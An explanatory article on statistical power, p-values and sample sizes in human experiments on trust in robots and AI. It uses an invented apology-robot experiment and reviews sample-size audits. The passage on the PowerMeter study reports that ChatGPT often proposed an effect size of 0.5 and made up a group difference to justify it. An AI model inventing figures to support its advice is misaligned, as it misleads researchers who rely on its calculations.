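# Statistical power and multiple comparisons in human-subject studies of AI trust and deception

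## What the studies measure and how a result is tested

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment gives a statistically significant result when a true effect of a stated size exists. The problem of multiple comparisons arises when researchers run many tests in one study, because each extra test is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Both issues affect human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people respond to and work with robots, and related research on chatbots and other AI systems. Researchers in these fields run experiments, often on a few dozen volunteers, to learn when people trust a machine, when they act on its advice, and how they react when it misleads them.

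People who write rules for AI rely on claims about human behaviour, and experiments on people are the main evidence for those claims. A law that puts a human in charge of an AI system is based on the assumption that the human will sometimes overrule it, and a ban on manipulative AI needs some account of which techniques change what people do. A chance result from forty students can end up supporting a rule, and people can stop discussing a real danger because researchers looked for it in too small a sample. Anyone relying on a finding therefore has to ask how many people took part and whether that was enough, how many comparisons the researchers ran, whether the questionnaire measures what its name suggests, and whether the researchers chose their analysis before or after they saw the data. It also matters whether anyone has repeated the study, what experiments on deceptive machines in particular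 have established, and how much of the original uncertainty policy documents report when they cite the finding.

### A robot that apologises

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a robot should apologise after a mistake. (The experiment and its numbers are invented.) She recruits 60 adults through a university mailing list and gives each of them a voucher. They come to the laboratory one at a time and sort parcels with a robot, which recommends a bin for each parcel. In the third round, the robot drops a parcel into the wrong bin, a mistake the researcher has programmed. A computer has randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions, or versions of the experience. Thirty people hear the robot say that it chose the wrong bin and that it apologises. For the other thirty, it carries on in silence.

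Each participant then rates the robot's reliability and competence from 1 to 7 on a questionnaire, and the researcher averages that person's answers into a trust score. In the next round, the robot recommends a bin for a parcel with a smudged label, and the researcher records whether the participant follows the recommendation. The trust score and the choice of bin are the experiment's outcomes, the quantities the researcher measures for each participant and compares between conditions.

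The computer randomly assigns sixty people to two groups, only one of which receives the apology. Any difference between the groups in age, patience or feelings about robots is therefore due to chance. If the groups then differ in trust, the gap comes from the apology, chance, or both. Significance testing is used to judge whether chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot that was made to fail in three of them, by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. The robot either said nothing about a failure or both apologised and admitted it, sometimes fixing the problem too. People trusted the robot more if it spoke after misplacing a piece or failing to grip one, but the researchers found no significant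 difference after a freeze. The design cannot separate the effect of the apology from that of the admission or the repair.

Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) describe a planned online experiment in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*. Each of the four groups will hear either a plain or a humorous apology after either a small or a large error. The results may show which apology works better, but they cannot show whether apologising works at all, because there is no comparison group that hears no apology.

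The parcel experiment has a between-subjects design, in which each person experiences one condition and the researcher compares different people. In a within-subjects design, she would put the same 60 people through two mistakes, one with an apology and one without, and compare each person with themselves. That removes a lot of noise, since someone who gives every machine a 6 does so both times. The drawback is that the robot has already let the person down once by the time it makes the second mistake. Researchers usually deal with this by counterbalancing, where half of the participants get the apology after the first mistake and half after the second.

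Tabatabaei and colleagues mixed the two designs. Each participant experienced all three of the robot's reactions, in varied order, but only one pattern of failures, either the same failure three times or three different ones. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured the same people's trust at the start and after a success, a scripted failure, an apology and a short pause for reflection. Trust partly recovered after the apology. Ruling out that trust simply recovers with time would require a comparison group that hears no apology.

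### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude or expectation towards a machine, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is how the person responds to the machine's advice or actions, such as by following or overriding them. In the parcel experiment, the ratings measure trust and the choice of bin measures reliance. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a more dramatic example from earlier work, in which researchers recorded whether people followed a robot out of a building in a simulated emergency.

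Researchers have often confused trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is a behaviour. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments on whether people trust an AI system more when it comes with explanations. One team defined trust as the share of cases in which people went along with the system, and found that explanations raised it. The other team used a survey scale and found no effect. These results may not conflict, since the first team measured reliance and the second measured trust.

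It is uncertain how closely people's stated trust in AI predicts their reliance on it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 between stated trust and how often people accepted an AI system's advice. However, the researchers computed these correlations after pooling interactions by trust level, which averages out individual variation, so the link for any one person is probably much weaker. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted AI little but relied on it heavily, and trusted human teaching staff highly but relied on them little. Scharowski and colleagues also cite an older experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

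More reliance is not always better, because the advice may be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. People rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. So the researcher with the parcels also has to know which bin was right. If the robot's next recommendation is wrong, an apology that persuades people to follow that recommendation does harm, even if they rate the robot warmly afterwards.

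### Deception by the machine and by the researcher

A deception study tests how people respond to a machine that misleads them, whether they notice, and how it changes them. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), for instance, a robot teases people with an ice-cream seller's tricks while handing them something, and the researchers measure the effect mostly by questionnaire. For *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, Esposito, Rossi and Rossi searched two large databases and found 16 studies in which researchers had programmed a robot to mislead the participants themselves.

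That number depends on how researchers define deception. Some scholars count any show of emotion by a robot as deception, since it leads people to believe the emotion is real. By that definition, the parcel robot deceives people whenever it apologises, so the parcel experiment is a deception study. Esposito and colleagues would exclude it, because they kept only studies whose text described the robot's behaviour as deceptive.

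A researcher may also mislead participants about the study itself. She might tell them that she is studying teamwork and not mention that the robot's mistake is programmed, because people who know that an error is staged are unlikely to hold it against the robot. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a study that told participants a chatbot would mimic human behaviour but withheld its conversational strategies until the closing interview. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) discusses another common arrangement, the "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a hidden person controls the robot.

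The ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA) permits researchers to deceive participants only if the value of the research justifies it and no honest procedure is feasible. It prohibits deception when researchers can reasonably expect the study to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Researchers must also explain the deception to participants, a step called debriefing, no later than the end of data collection. Deception by the researcher and deception by the machine can each occur without the other. For example, if a researcher announces that a robot will sometimes lie and asks people to catch it, only the robot misleads them.

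### From the ratings to a published claim

Suppose the apology group's average trust score is 5.0 and the silent group's is 4.4. The researcher starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that apologies don't affect trust and the gap of 0.6 is due to chance. She then computes a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were true. With 30 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.0 (a measure of how far individual scores spread around their average), p is 0.024. This means that if apologies had no effect, about 24 in every 1,000 such experiments would produce a gap of 0.6 or more in either direction.

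Before collecting any data, she chose a significance level, or alpha, which is the false-positive rate she accepts for one test. The conventional alpha is 5%. Her p-value of 0.024 is below 0.05, so she calls the result statistically significant. She commits a false positive if she declares an effect when apologies do nothing, and a false negative if apologies work but her test misses the effect. *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar, gives the American Statistical Association's position that scientific conclusions and policy decisions should not depend only on whether a p-value falls below a threshold such as 0.05.

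The p-value of 0.024 is calculated on the assumption that apologies do nothing, so it is not the probability that they do nothing, and 97.6% is not the probability that they work. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if apologies have no effect, every significant result in their favour is a false positive, so the chance that a significant result is a false positive is not 5%. A small p-value also does not guarantee that a repeat will succeed, because even if the true gap were exactly 0.6, an identical second experiment would have an even chance of a larger p-value. With enough participants a trivial gap becomes significant, so the p-value does not measure the size of the effect.

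Even trained people often misinterpret p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies covering more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals. In one of those studies, 80% of methodology instructors gave at least one wrong answer to six true-or-false questions about a significant result. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022), a guide for human-robot interaction researchers, defines the p-value correctly but then explains a value below alpha as a low probability that the result is a false positive. This is one of the misreadings that Greenland and colleagues reject.

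The researcher can report the size of the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation. In her study, d is 0.6. If the scores follow a bell curve and she picks one person at random from each group, the one who heard the apology gives the higher rating about two times in three. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels are only conventions, and a "small" effect can matter a great deal if millions of people use the machine.

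Power is the probability that a test avoids a false negative when the true effect has a stated size. The University of Chicago's *How Many Participants Should I Recruit?*, a guide for HRI researchers, recommends a power of 80% for in-person experiments. The parcel experiment had 30 people in each of two groups, and Bartlett and colleagues put its power at roughly 47.5% for a medium effect (a true d of 0.5). The researcher got a significant result, but a study with that power would miss a medium effect slightly more than half the time.

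A confidence interval shows how precisely she has measured the effect. Her 95% interval for the gap in trust runs from 0.08 to 1.12 points, so her data are compatible with an apology that barely affects trust and with one that changes it by a full point on the scale. If many researchers repeated the study and the assumptions held, 95% of their intervals would contain the true gap. The 95% is not the probability that any one finished interval contains the true value, because that interval either contains it or does not. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), which pools earlier studies, misreads its interval of 0.174 to 0.210 for a correlation by taking the true value to lie inside it "with 95% certainty".

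The experiment also recorded whether people followed the robot's next recommendation, as a measure of reliance. Of the 30 people who heard the apology, 21 did so, against 18 of the 30 who heard nothing. The p-value of 0.42 does not show that apologies have no effect on behaviour. The confidence interval runs from 14 percentage points fewer followers to 34 points more, so the experiment leaves open whether an apology reduces reliance, increases it or has little effect.

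The researcher's data support the modest claim that, in this laboratory, people who heard an apology rated the robot somewhat higher than people who did not. A title such as "Robot apologies restore trust" would overstate the result, because she never measured trust before the mistake and cannot know that the apology restored it. A news story saying that people obey robots that apologize would rely on the one outcome where she found almost no effect.

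Real papers can also claim more than their tests support. Tabatabaei and colleagues state in their abstract that repeating the same failure reduced trust and perceived intelligence less than a run of different failures did. Only one of their four direct comparisons of the two patterns reached significance, which was for perceived intelligence after the second failure, with a p-value just under 0.05. After the third failure, the p-value for perceived intelligence was 0.84. For trust, the p-values were 0.39 after the second failure and 0.38 after the third.

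## How sample size limits what a study can find

The parcel experiment, with 30 people in each group, had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a medium effect. That chance depends on how much the researcher's estimate of the apology's effect would vary if she reran the experiment many times with new volunteers. The typical size of this variation is called the standard error. For an effect measured as Cohen's d, with n people in each group, the standard error is about √(2/n). With 30 per group, that is 0.26, more than half the medium effect of 0.5.

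A result is significant at the 5% level if the estimate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The estimates form a bell curve around the true effect, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. For 80% of her estimates to pass the 1.96 mark, the true effect therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting d equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives the number of people she needs in each group for 80% power:

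n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

This underestimates the number of people needed by one or two because it treats the standard deviation as known, when the researcher has to estimate it from her data. The table also gives the exact numbers.

| True effect (d) | Per group, by the formula | Per group, exact | Total, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 ("large") | 25 | 26 | 52 |
| 0.5 ("medium") | 63 | 64 | 128 |
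| 0.4 | 98 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.2 ("small") | 392 | 394 | 788 |

Because the formula squares d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. *MOFU* (2025), a study of how lifelike a fluffy robot's movements look, used the calculator G\*Power and reports the same 64 per group for a medium effect. The formula can also estimate power from sample size. With 30 per group, a true d of 0.5 is 1.94 standard errors from zero, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance, so slightly fewer than half of such studies would reach significance. An exact calculation gives 48%, which agrees with the 47.5% that Bartlett and colleagues read off a graph.

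### When a small study gets a significant result

Suppose the true effect of the apology is a d of 0.4 and the researcher recruits 15 people per group. Her power is a little under 19%, so she will miss the effect more than four times in five.

The rest of the time she gets a significant result, but it is bound to misstate the size of the effect. With so few participants, an observed d has to be about 0.75 or more to reach significance. If she measured the effect at its true size, 0.4, she would have to report no significant effect. Any significant result in the apology's favour makes the effect look at least 87% larger than it is.

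Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect. For 15 people per group and a true d of 0.4, the ratio is about 2.3, compared with 1.12 at 80% power. They also calculate how often a significant estimate points in the wrong direction. Here that would mean finding that apologies reduce trust, which would happen in fewer than one in a hundred significant results. In general, they find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs when it falls below about 10%.

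One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a survey in which women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between parts of the menstrual cycle, with a p-value of 0.035. Polls show that few people change their minds during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as a generous guess at the true difference. The survey's standard error was about 8 points. With these figures, its power was 6%, and a significant result would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and overstate the size of the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average (the exaggeration ratio).

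Statisticians disagree about how useful these calculations are. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they are valuable for teaching but help little with designing a study or interpreting its result. It recommends that researchers instead report the smallest effect that could have reached significance, which is 0.75 in the example above. Finding that number doesn't require a guess about the true effect. The calculations do, so a sceptic who assumes a tiny true effect can make almost any finding look exaggerated. Lakens (2025) describes an exchange in which Gelman said that he saw the calculations as mainly rhetorical and would not use them in practice, a weaker position than the 2014 paper took.

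Small studies make effects look too large when journals and readers pay attention only to significant results. If researchers published every result, the overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out.

### The share of significant findings that are true

According to *The N-Pact Factor*, power still matters when a result is significant, because low power raises the proportion of false positives in a body of research. The paper calls the opposite belief a common misconception.

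Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas about trust in robots, of which 200 are true and 800 are false. With alpha at 5%, the false ideas produce 40 significant results by chance. If power is 80%, the true ideas produce 160, so 80% of the significant results are true. If power is 20%, the true ideas produce only 40 and the false ideas still produce 40, so half of the significant results are false.

The general formula comes from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*:

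share true = power × R / (power × R + alpha)

R is the prior odds that an effect exists, or the number of true ideas researchers test for every false one. In the example it is 200/800, or 0.25. The share of significant findings that are true depends heavily on R, which is a guess in any field. If half of the ideas were true (R = 1), 80% of significant findings would be true even with power of 20%.

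Ioannidis also allows for bias, meaning anything in the design, analysis or reporting that turns what should have been a null result into a finding. If this happens to 30% of the results that should have been null, then with power of 80% and R at 0.25, the share of findings that are true drops from 80% to 39%. Recruiting enough people to raise power to 100% would increase that share only to 43%. A larger sample reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't stop a researcher from trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked.

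In *Why Most Results of Socio-Technical Security User Studies Are False*, Groß (2021) applied this reasoning to experiments on how people use security technology, a nearby field. Using the same values for R and bias, and correcting for multiple tests, Groß expected only 48 of 142 significant results (34%) to be true. That figure comes from a simulation based on assumed inputs, and nobody repeated the 142 tests to check the results.

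Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but they call Ioannidis's argument partly circular. In their view, his model makes it impossible for any study to provide more than modest evidence, so it is no surprise that most findings come out false. The formula is a good guide to how power affects the reliability of findings, but calculating what percentage of findings about trust in AI are true also requires good estimates of R and of bias.

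### Why interactions need more people

The parcel researcher might next ask whether an apology works as well after a large error as after a small one. She would need four groups, one for each combination of error size (small or large) and response (apology or silence). She would then estimate an interaction, which is the difference between the apology's effect after a small error and its effect after a large one.

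With N people in total and a standard deviation of σ, a simple comparison of two groups has a standard error of 2σ/√N. The interaction combines four averages, each from only N/4 people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. Suppose the apology has a d of 0.5 after a small error, which takes 128 people to detect in a two-group study. If a large error removes the effect completely, the interaction is also 0.5, and the study needs four times as many people, or 512, to bring the standard error back down. If a large error only halves the effect, the interaction is 0.25 and the study needs sixteen times as many, or 2,048. If a large error completely reverses the effect, so that the apology reduces trust by as much as it raises trust after a small error, the interaction is 1.0 and 128 people are enough.

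Researchers often add a second factor without increasing the number of people in each group. The research-methods blog Data Colada calculates that if a study of one factor had 80% power, a follow-up that adds a second factor with the same number of people per group has 51% power to detect an interaction in which the second factor removes the original effect.

The figure of sixteen also appears in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, but he compares the interaction with the average effect across both settings. If a treatment has an effect of 25 in one group of people and 15 in another, the average is 20 and the interaction is 10, half as large. A study with 80% power for the average has only 10% power for this interaction, and estimates of the interaction that reach significance are on average more than three times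 too large. If the effects are 40 and 0, the interaction needs no more people than the average does. A researcher therefore has to specify the effect she expects in each setting before she can calculate the sample size. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* gives recommendations for 12 types of interaction, grouped by whether the second factor reverses, removes or weakens the effect.

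Standard calculators make it easy to miss this. In an example from Bartlett and colleagues, a robot or a human teaches either easy or hard material, and G\*Power gives a total of 125 people for a "medium" effect. That is enough to detect an average difference of half a standard deviation between the robot and the human, but an interaction only if the robot's advantage differs by a full standard deviation between easy and hard material.

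### Measuring the same people more than once

A researcher who can't recruit hundreds of people can put each participant through both conditions. This takes about (1 − r)/2 as many people in total as separate groups would, where r is the correlation between participants' scores in the two conditions. With r at 0.5, it takes a quarter as many. Bartlett and colleagues give an example in which the sample drops from 152 people to 40, which is right only if r is about 0.5. With r at 0.2, the same experiment would need about 60.

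*Bloom* (2025), a study of behaviour-change support that uses a language model, had 54 participants. This gave it 80% power to detect a change within individuals of d = 0.39 or more, but a difference between its two groups had to be at least d = 0.78 for the study to have the same power.

When the same people go through several conditions, each condition can affect the next. People get tired, learn the task or carry over an impression from earlier rounds. *Argus* (Wang, Eiselmayer and colleagues, 2020) points out that common power calculators usually ignore such effects, and introduces a tool that simulates them. Counterbalancing the order evens out tiredness and practice, but doesn't fully solve the problem if a robot's apology has a lasting effect, because people who hear it first take a changed opinion of the robot into the round without one.

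A repeated-measures power calculation can also be correct but test for the wrong effect. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* planned for 30 people, assuming a medium effect and a correlation of 0.5. The calculation was for a test of whether trust differed at all across five points in time. The robot's scripted failure could produce such a difference by itself, so the planned 80% power is a poor guide to the study's chance of detecting the effect of the apology.

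### Choosing the effect size to plan for

All of these calculations need a value for the effect before the experiment that is meant to measure it. Researchers often run a small pilot study and plan for the effect it finds. Suppose the researcher treats her study of 15 people per group as a pilot and gets a significant d of 0.75. An exact calculation using that effect gives a required sample of 29 people per group for the main study. If the true d is 0.4, the main study has a power of about 32%. A disappointing pilot result can also lead her to drop an idea that was right.

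Published results have the same problem if journals prefer significant findings. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) took an effect size of 0.25 from related work, calculated that it needed 27 people and recruited 32. It describes the study as exploratory and backs up the statistics with interviews. The figure of 27 makes sense if 0.25 is on the f² scale, where it corresponds to a d of 1.0 between two equal groups. The facial-expression study also planned for 0.25, but on the f scale, where it corresponds to a d of 0.5. Anyone who borrows "0.25" from another paper without checking the scale could recruit only a quarter of the people they need.

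Many researchers plan for a d of 0.5 because Cohen called it medium. According to Wang and colleagues, Cohen based the guideline on data on human height and IQ, and reviews in software engineering found a different spread of effects in that field. Planning with software does not remove the temptation to use 0.5. In *PowerMeter*, Martius, Struck and colleagues (2026) asked 60 computer science students to plan a study with a stated design. Only 14 of the 29 who used G\*Power entered every setting correctly. Students who used ChatGPT with the older GPT-4o model almost always got the settings right, but the chatbot often proposed a d of 0.5 and then made up a difference between the groups to justify it.

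A better approach is to start from the smallest effect that would matter. A warehouse manager might decide that an apology is worth programming only if it raises trust by at least 0.3 points. That is a d of 0.3 on the parcel scale, and detecting it takes about 175 people per group. *A Multi-faceted Mess* (Beribisky, Alter and Cribbie, 2025) reviewed 443 power analyses in leading psychology journals and found that researchers rarely justified their effect size this way. It is hard to do because few people can say how many points on a trust questionnaire make a practical difference.

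Gelman and Carlin object that the smallest effect that matters may still be larger than any realistic effect. A study planned around it would then have little power to detect the true effect, and its significant results would be exaggerated. This is a good reason to distrust a surprising result from such a study but a weaker reason to plan a larger one, since someone who doesn't care about effects below 0.3 loses little by missing them. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing several possible effect sizes, which at least shows how much the required sample size depends on the assumed effect.

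Another option is to plan for precision, which doesn't require guessing the effect. The parcel researcher's confidence interval extended about half a point on either side of her estimate. To narrow that to 0.2 points, she would need roughly 190 people per group, whatever the true effect is. Beribisky and colleagues found that researchers almost never combined this kind of planning with a power analysis.

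### Power calculated after the results

Some researchers calculate power after the experiment, using the effect they observed. They often do this to explain a nonsignificant result, arguing that the effect may still be real because power was low.

For a given test and sample size, the p-value completely determines this "observed power". A p-value of 0.05 always gives about 50%. The parcel researcher's p-value for trust, 0.024, gives 63%, and her p-value for following the robot's recommendation, 0.42, gives 13%. She learns nothing new from the 13%, because a high p-value always comes with low observed power. Her confidence interval is more useful, because it shows which effects are compatible with her data.

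A power calculation done after the experiment can be informative if the effect size comes from outside the study, such as from a careful review of earlier studies. Bartlett and colleagues accept this use. Gelman and Carlin recommend it, especially for significant results, which researchers seldom think to check. They used polling data to calculate that the voting survey had 6% power. Using the survey's own estimate of 17 points would have made its power look adequate.

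### Whether a sample can be too large

Bartlett and colleagues warn that overpowered studies, like underpowered ones, tend to produce exaggerated and misleading results. They mean online experiments with hundreds or thousands of participants, in which a very small difference can be statistically significant.

Significant results exaggerate small effects less when the sample is large. If an apology has a true d of only 0.05, a twentieth of a point on the parcel scale, a study with 10,000 people per group has about 94% power, and its significant estimates overstate the effect by only about 3% on average. With 15 people per group, a significant estimate would be at least fifteen times the true effect. If apologies have no effect, the false-positive rate is 5% whether the study has 30 people or 30,000.

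Someone who sees only "p < 0.001" could still wrongly think that the apology matters. Reporting the effect size with its confidence interval, which here would run from about 0.02 to 0.08, would show that the effect is tiny. Bartlett and colleagues make a similar point later in their paper, writing that overpowered studies are not statistically wrong and criticising those that report significance without effect sizes. Their other objection, that unnecessary participants waste time and money, is reasonable. Beribisky and colleagues reply that if a researcher can responsibly recruit more people than the calculation requires, there is little reason to stop, because the extra participants make the estimate more precise.

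A large sample can make a biased estimate look precise, and reporting effect sizes does not fix this. If people in the apology group guess the study's purpose and rate the robot generously to be helpful, the estimate of the apology's effect will be too high however many people take part. With 10,000 people per group, the confidence interval will be very narrow but centred on that inflated estimate.

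## How many participants published studies recruit

The parcel researcher needs 128 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect between two groups. Several teams have audited published papers to see how many people researchers recruit and how they justify that number. These audits cover robot experiments, user studies of explainable AI, and human-computer interaction in general, so only part of the evidence comes from studies of trust.

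### Robot experiments

Bartlett and colleagues reviewed the papers from the HRI 2020 and RO-MAN 2019 conferences and found 68 that compared at least two conditions on human participants. Only five reported a power analysis, all of them at HRI. Three used it to choose a sample size, and the other two calculated power only after the experiment.

The three papers that calculated a sample size in advance contained five experiments. Three of these each needed 32 people and recruited 47, 51 and 72. Another needed 73 and recruited 99. The last paper reported only that it needed fewer than 250 people, and it recruited 49. Meeting these requirements ensures adequate power only if the true effect is at least as large as the one assumed. For example, 32 people in two groups give 80% power only if the true d is at least about 1.0.

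Bartlett and colleagues write that all 68 papers should have reported power. This is a little strict, since they excluded only pilot studies and later exempt exploratory research. They looked at just one year of each conference and did not record how many people took part in the other 63 papers.

*Crisis Ahead?* (Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, 2022) collects nine recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, and reports how large those studies were. The table shows the four topics with a median sample size. Its last two columns give the smallest effect that a study of the median size could detect with 80% power, first with two equal groups and then with everyone going through both conditions (assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two scores).

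| Topic | Studies | Median sample | Smallest d, two groups | Smallest d, same people twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal space around robots | 27 | 37 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Trust between children and robots | 20 | 29 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Robots at work | 81 | 22 | 1.3 | 0.63 |
| The uncanny valley (unease at robots that look almost human) | 49 | 21 | 1.3 | 0.64 |

The median trust study had 29 people, or 14 to 15 per group when split into two groups. A study of that size would have 80% power only if an apology raised trust by at least 1.1 points on the parcel scale, nearly twice the 0.6-point gap the researcher observed. Samples were even smaller in robot-assisted cognitive training, where about three quarters of 53 studies had fewer than 20 people.

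Effects as large as d = 1.1 are probably rare. Leichtmann and colleagues report that most of the meta-analyses found small to moderate effects. They also cite an average correlation of 0.21 from a century of social psychology research, which corresponds to a d of about 0.43. A two-group study with 29 people would detect an effect of that size about one time in five.

The medians combine studies with different designs, and the last column shows how much that matters. A sample of 29 is far too small for many between-subjects questions but reasonable for some within-subjects ones. Leichtmann and colleagues call their work a first, preliminary estimate because they relied on topics for which someone had already pooled the studies. Those studies also date from 2021 or earlier, and researchers may recruit more people now.

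### Experiments with AI and other software

Developers of explainable AI often run user studies to test whether explaining an AI system's output makes the system easier to understand or trust. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers on such studies, published between 2012 and mid-2022. They accepted almost any reason for a sample size, including a tight budget, a rule of thumb or the example of earlier studies, but 194 papers (88%) gave none. Of the 126 papers that used only quantitative methods, 111 reported no power analysis.

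A paper that gives no reason for its sample size may still have had enough participants, and Peters and Carman did not calculate the statistical power of any study. They found that papers that gave a reason tended to have larger samples.

They also found that 150 of the papers had at least one sentence presenting a result as true of users or people in general. Of those papers, 127 gave no reason for their sample size. For example, one paper included the claim that explanations make people see an AI system's errors as less incorrect but do not improve trust. The criterion is strict, because a single sentence in the present tense could be enough to count as a broad claim.

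Peters and Carman report no evidence that quantitative papers with broad claims had larger samples (p = 0.061). This is their weakest finding. When they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed, broad claims were associated with larger samples (p = 0.027).

The largest audit covers CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction (HCI). Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, used the language model GPT-4o to extract statistics from all 1,692 quantitative papers that CHI published from 2019 to 2023. They could use effect sizes from only 599 papers, in which the median sample was 50 for comparisons between groups and 28.5 for comparisons within the same people. CHI papers cover all kinds of software and devices, so these figures describe a neighbouring field rather than research on trust in AI specifically.

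Sample sizes and effect sizes vary a lot between areas of HCI, as the table shows for between-group comparisons. The typical effect is the middle of the reported range, converted from a correlation to d with the formula that Ortloff and colleagues use. The last column assumes two equal groups.

| Research area | Median sample | Typical reported d | Smallest d with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 50 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
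| Security and privacy | 244 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Collaborative and social computing | 195 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Virtual reality | 32 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| Mixed and augmented reality | 24 | 0.67 | 1.2 |

A typical study in security and privacy is just large enough to detect a typical effect. In virtual reality, where participants usually need a headset and a place in the laboratory, the typical study has about 30% power to detect the typical effect. For CHI as a whole, power is about 33%. These estimates are probably too high, since many experiments split their participants into more than two groups and published effects tend to be exaggerated. Ortloff and colleagues found that papers with smaller samples reported somewhat larger effects, and suggest that this may be partly due to publication bias and selective reporting. The row for mixed and augmented reality is based on only 13 papers.

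Many papers leave out effect sizes, which gives later researchers little information for planning sample sizes. Ortloff and colleagues manually reviewed a random sample of CHI papers from 2023 and found that only 30 of the 57 that reported conventional significance tests gave at least one standardized effect size.

Extraction by a language model also introduces errors. In a check against 25 papers that a researcher had read, GPT-4o missed about a third of the relevant effect sizes but invented none. It got 12 of 64 sample sizes wrong, so the medians are approximate.

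Few HCI researchers seem to use power analysis to plan their studies. Ortloff and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers used one. They also cite their own earlier audit of security studies with software developers, in which 5 of 54 did. Twenty of those 54 studies reported enough detail to calculate power. All 20 had too little power to detect small effects, and 11 had too little even for large ones.

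In *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)*, Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues (2025) audited five years of *Human Factors*, a journal on how people work with technology. Most articles mentioned none of the transparency practices the team looked for, which included justifying the sample size.

### Reasons that researchers give

Researchers often choose a sample size because other researchers recruit similar numbers. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, examined the papers from CHI 2014 and found 560 user studies that stated their sample size. The most common number of participants was 12, the median was 18, and 70% of the studies had fewer than 30. These figures are a poor guide for experiments because they include interviews and usability tests, where a dozen people can be enough. Caine published them to show researchers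 what is normal in the field, but warned against relying on them alone, because a common sample size isn't necessarily the right one.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, justify their sample size with both a power analysis and a comparison to other studies. They asked 100 people to talk to several versions of a language model, some modified to be better at inferring what users think and feel, and to rank the replies. Half of the participants ranked four versions of one model and half ranked five versions of another. Their power analysis showed they needed 37 and 30 people for the two groups, so 50 per group was enough. They also say that 100 participants exceeds the norm at CHI.

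The power analysis by Gong and colleagues depends on the effect they assumed, a Kendall's W of 0.10, and the comparison with CHI adds nothing to it. Kendall's W measures how far people agree in their rankings, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. If the true value were 0.05, the study would need 73 and 60 people, so 50 per group would be too few. Gong and colleagues conclude that the improvements are often too subtle for users to notice, but a study can support that conclusion only if it had a good chance of detecting any difference that would matter.

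Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) recruited far fewer participants for *It makes you think* and were more open about how this limited their statistical power. They tested whether short critiques of an AI system's suggestions make people think more critically. Twelve people saw the critiques and 12 did not. They report a power of 0.47 for large effects, and the smallest effect they could detect with 80% power was a d of 1.2. Differences on questionnaires about reflective thinking and trust had d values between 0.45 and 0.49, and none was significant. The confidence interval for a d of 0.49 runs from roughly −0.3 to 1.3 with groups this small, so the critiques may have had a large effect or none.

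In *It makes you think*, Drosos and colleagues say that they would have needed 52 people for 80% power to detect a large effect, which would have been prohibitively expensive. Their main aim was to understand how people experienced the critiques, and 24 interviews can do that. The subtitle's claim that the critiques "help restore critical thinking" rests on those interviews, since the questionnaires could not settle it. This explanation of the sample size is much more useful to readers than a favourable comparison with the CHI median would have been. The researchers are similarly frank in *Usable Is Not Enough*, a 2026 study of trust in an AI tool for literature reviews. They note that with 63 people they could reliably detect only large differences between subgroups, with a d of about 0.8.

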